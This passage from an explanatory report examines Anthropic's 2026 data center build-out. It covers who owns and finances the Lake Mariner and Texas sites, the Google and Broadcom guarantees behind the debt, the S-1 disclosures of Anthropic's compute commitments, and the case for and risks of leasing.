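In New York, data centers were probably running by late 2026. The first Fluidstack building at Lake Mariner started up around May and was fully delivered by July, and part of a second building beside it was powered up by November. In Texas, Cipher had not begun its scheduled deliveries at Barber Lake at the start of November, and the status of Abernathy was unknown. Anthropic could still keep its promise for both states if one Texas data hall opened before the end of the year.

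Lake Mariner had 126 MW with power in early November, about a tenth of the 1,300 MW that $50 billion might buy, and only the 42 MW in CB-3 was in full commercial service. Epoch's log listed Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW in October, about eight times as much as Lake Mariner. Even if that figure is also partly a projection, Anthropic was getting far more computing from Amazon than from the sites in its own plan.

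If the November schedules hold, Lake Mariner will have 210 MW running at the end of the year, and part of Barber Lake and possibly Abernathy will also be running. The last building at Lake Mariner, the rest of Barber Lake and all of River Bend will follow in 2027. Anthropic's timetable was accurate about when the first site would open but misleading about how much would be running by the end of 2026.

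## Who owns the data centers, and who carries the cost and the risk?

Anthropic owns very little of what its plan has produced. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf owns the buildings, a financing company owns the chips, and Anthropic pays to use both. Outside investors provided most of the money, and Google and Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss if the payments stop.

### The contracts at Lake Mariner

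Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the financing. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion from institutional investors at 7.75% interest to construct the buildings. These companies own the buildings, which are collateral for the debt, and TeraWulf has committed to fund their completion.

Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Its ten-year leases are worth about $6.7 billion, and extension options could raise that to about $16 billion, according to Cooley. The rent averages $670 million a year over the first ten years. About $248 million of that goes to interest on the debt, and the rest has to repay the lenders, cover TeraWulf's costs and provide its profit.

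Google provided a $3.2 billion guarantee in return for rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The guarantee takes effect for each building when its lease begins. If Fluidstack then stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. The guarantee equals the debt but covers less than half of the rent, so it mainly protects the lenders. TeraWulf's shareholders could still lose the rest of the rent.

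Anthropic, the likely user, pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and operating the equipment. It separately leases racks of TPU chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, which borrows money to buy them. AI XPV Platform is a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one set of assets and debts. In July, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* still listed Fluidstack as the owner of the site's computing capacity, but by late August Epoch AI listed AI XPV Platform as the owner of the chips.

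| | Owner | Debt | Who pays | Who guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | TeraWulf's project companies | $3.2 billion | Fluidstack, which Anthropic pays | Google |
| Chips (for several sites) | AI XPV Platform | $34.5 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom, for $30 billion of the debt |

### Who lent the money for the chips?

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending to AI XPV Platform, alongside Blackstone and a group of banks. *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), a notice from Apollo's law firm, Latham & Watkins, confirms the lenders and rounds the amount up to $35 billion. The money pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, far more than Lake Mariner can hold. Lenders release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never exceeds the collateral by much.

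Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders, or tranches:

- A1 lent $6 billion at one percentage point above US Treasury yields, with Broadcom's support.
- A2 lent $24 billion at 5.75%, also with Broadcom's support.
- B lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without Broadcom's support, and gets its money back last.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $10 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would still be owed $20 billion. Broadcom would pay that, and the B lenders would lose everything.

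A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do, which would save up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's support is worth roughly that saving, minus the part that comes from A2 being repaid first.

Broadcom almost certainly guarantees this debt, judging by Epoch AI, which gives the terms of each tranche. Private Equity Wire, citing Bloomberg, expected Broadcom to guarantee the chips' residual value, which means making up the difference if used chips sell for too little. Dina, also citing Bloomberg, wrote instead that Google stood behind a $35 billion loan for chips at five data centers. Google does guarantee Fluidstack's rent at five data centers, so Dina probably merged the two arrangements.

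Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. A contract published with the S-1 lets an Anthropic subsidiary pay for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56. It is unclear whether the notes cover any of the chips at Lake Mariner. Anthropic warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

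### What did the S-1 reveal?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, almost a year after the data center announcement. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, or about 3% of its revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub. It would have spent much more if it were building and paying for its own data centers. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025.

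Under its new approach, called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that partners run. Anthropic disclosed that the first one began operating in 2026. Lake Mariner's first Fluidstack building fits that timing. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus lists Fluidstack USA I Inc. as developing and helping to run data centers for Anthropic. That is a more modest role than the 2025 label of "investment" partner suggested.

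Under Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic is the only user and pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. Some coverage still described this as ownership, including Forlini's article, which said Anthropic Direct "essentially" meant setting up its own data centers.

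### How much has Anthropic committed to spend?

The latest total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, from an amendment to its S-1 dated 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

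Earlier articles gave much lower totals because the October version left this number blank, and reporters had to build their own from figures that measured different things:

- Forlini's $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of computing deals with an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic had kept that estimate out of its own table of commitments.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases.
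- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion.

Adding up all the figures does not give a correct total either, because some of the filing's categories overlap. Purchase commitments, leases that had not begun and agreements signed after June come to $832 billion. Including the TPU estimate raises this to at least $957 billion, more than Anthropic's own total.

Anthropic may never pay all of the $900.9 billion. An amendment of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027.

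The $50 billion plan is about one-eighteenth of the latest total, and less than Anthropic expects to pay in a single year. There is no public breakdown of the $50 billion, so it cannot be matched to any line in the filing. Two other figures are close to $50 billion. One is the $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun at the end of 2025, but that counts future rent and may include unrelated sites. The other is the $49.7 billion of debt that Epoch AI found financing the build-out, made up of $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five Fluidstack sites. Other companies borrowed this money, and the figure leaves out whatever they invested themselves. It also includes $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc, a joint venture between Fluidstack and Next Frontier that neither company mentioned in the original announcement.

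### How the arrangements changed in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic signed a lease directly with TeraWulf for a campus on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. The 20-year lease is worth about $19 billion, according to TeraWulf. SiliconANGLE reports that TeraWulf will invest $3–4 billion in the 401 MW campus, which should open in stages from late 2027. The rent works out at about $2.4 million per megawatt per year, roughly a quarter more than Fluidstack agreed to pay at Lake Mariner. Anthropic may have paid extra for speed, though prices for powered sites had probably also risen in the year between the two deals.

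On the same day, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% of the Abernathy joint venture in Texas to a group led by Fluidstack. SiliconANGLE gave the price as $450 million, but TeraWulf said it had invested that amount and was selling at a premium. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit* gives a price of $530 million, payable in three instalments by April 2027, which is more consistent with a premium. Fluidstack had made a 25-year, $9.5 billion commitment to the site, with Google backing $1.3 billion of it, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. The sale makes Fluidstack, until then mainly a tenant, a lead owner of the building as well.

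A much larger project in Hubbard, Texas, also depends on Google. *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in late July the developer Nexus Data Centers was in advanced talks to borrow $15 billion for a campus for Anthropic. Google agreed to guarantee four of Anthropic's leases there, along with contracts to buy electricity from a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on the site. In return, Google would probably receive about 20% of the data center and power project. Anthropic plans to use TPUs at Hubbard and pay for them through its financing arrangement with Broadcom.

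In August, Anthropic helped set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management will own Theseus with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) announced no sites, sizes or budget. The owners promised only "the majority of the equity" for each project, so Anthropic could still supply some of the remainder, although Dina concluded that it would not fund the buildings at all.

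In September, Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, the clearest exception to leasing. That is seven times what it spent on all property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that relied on one person for the capacity figure. It is not known where Anthropic will use the generators.

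Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR Solutions, the Texas company that ordered the machines from Caterpillar. But OnePWR needed money to complete the purchase, so Anthropic took over the orders and the installation. Leasing keeps spending off Anthropic's books only as long as its partners can raise the money themselves.

### The case for leasing

Leasing lets Anthropic reserve scarce buildings and power years ahead without choosing all the chips at the same time. Claude runs on chips from several makers, now including AMD, so Anthropic can wait until a building is nearly ready to decide what to install. Leasing also gives Anthropic more say over design and timing than an ordinary cloud customer has.

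Having too little capacity has been expensive for Anthropic, which bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to these purchases and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Anthropic intends to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct as its dedicated sites open.

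Dedicated sites also make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both sell it computing power and compete with it. Forlini describes Anthropic's concern that these companies could put their own computing needs first or learn about its business from what it buys.

The argument about capital has weakened since 2025. Anthropic could not have paid $50 billion itself when it announced the plan, but by October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Its stock-market listing closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). Those shares were worth about $93.5 billion, though some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders. Anthropic could now afford to own a project of that size, but doing so would leave less money for research and chips, and it could never buy everything it has agreed to rent.

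### The risks

Anthropic has to make many of these payments whether or not it needs the computing. Some of its contracts are take-or-pay, and some power and data center agreements run for 20 years with annual price increases. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom last only five years. A 20-year power contract could outlast the first lease by 15 years, and Anthropic would need three more generations of chips to use the electricity, at prices nobody can know today. Where it relies on gas plants at the site, Anthropic also pays the fuel costs, with no cap.

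Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little notice, according to Kahn. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion it owes in the year starting in October. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering them lower prices.

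Anthropic plans for weaker growth. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, while leases that had not begun grew more than sixfold by June, so its lease commitments roughly kept pace with sales. But quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, and the leases run further into the future than anyone can forecast demand with much confidence.

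Anthropic's partners are another weak point. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they lost access to outside financing. Epoch AI, however, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The evidence supports this only if large suppliers keep offering guarantees. Of the $34.5 billion for chips, lenders provided just $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Anthropic itself has had to guarantee up to $500 million of a data center provider's power contract.

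Anthropic also remains more dependent on Google than its move away from ordinary cloud services suggests. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with TPUs, rents it cloud capacity and is one of its main competitors. Google now guarantees $44 billion of data center rent, according to Dina, including the rent on Fluidstack's sites. If Fluidstack stopped paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google could take over the lease and would then control buildings designed for Anthropic.
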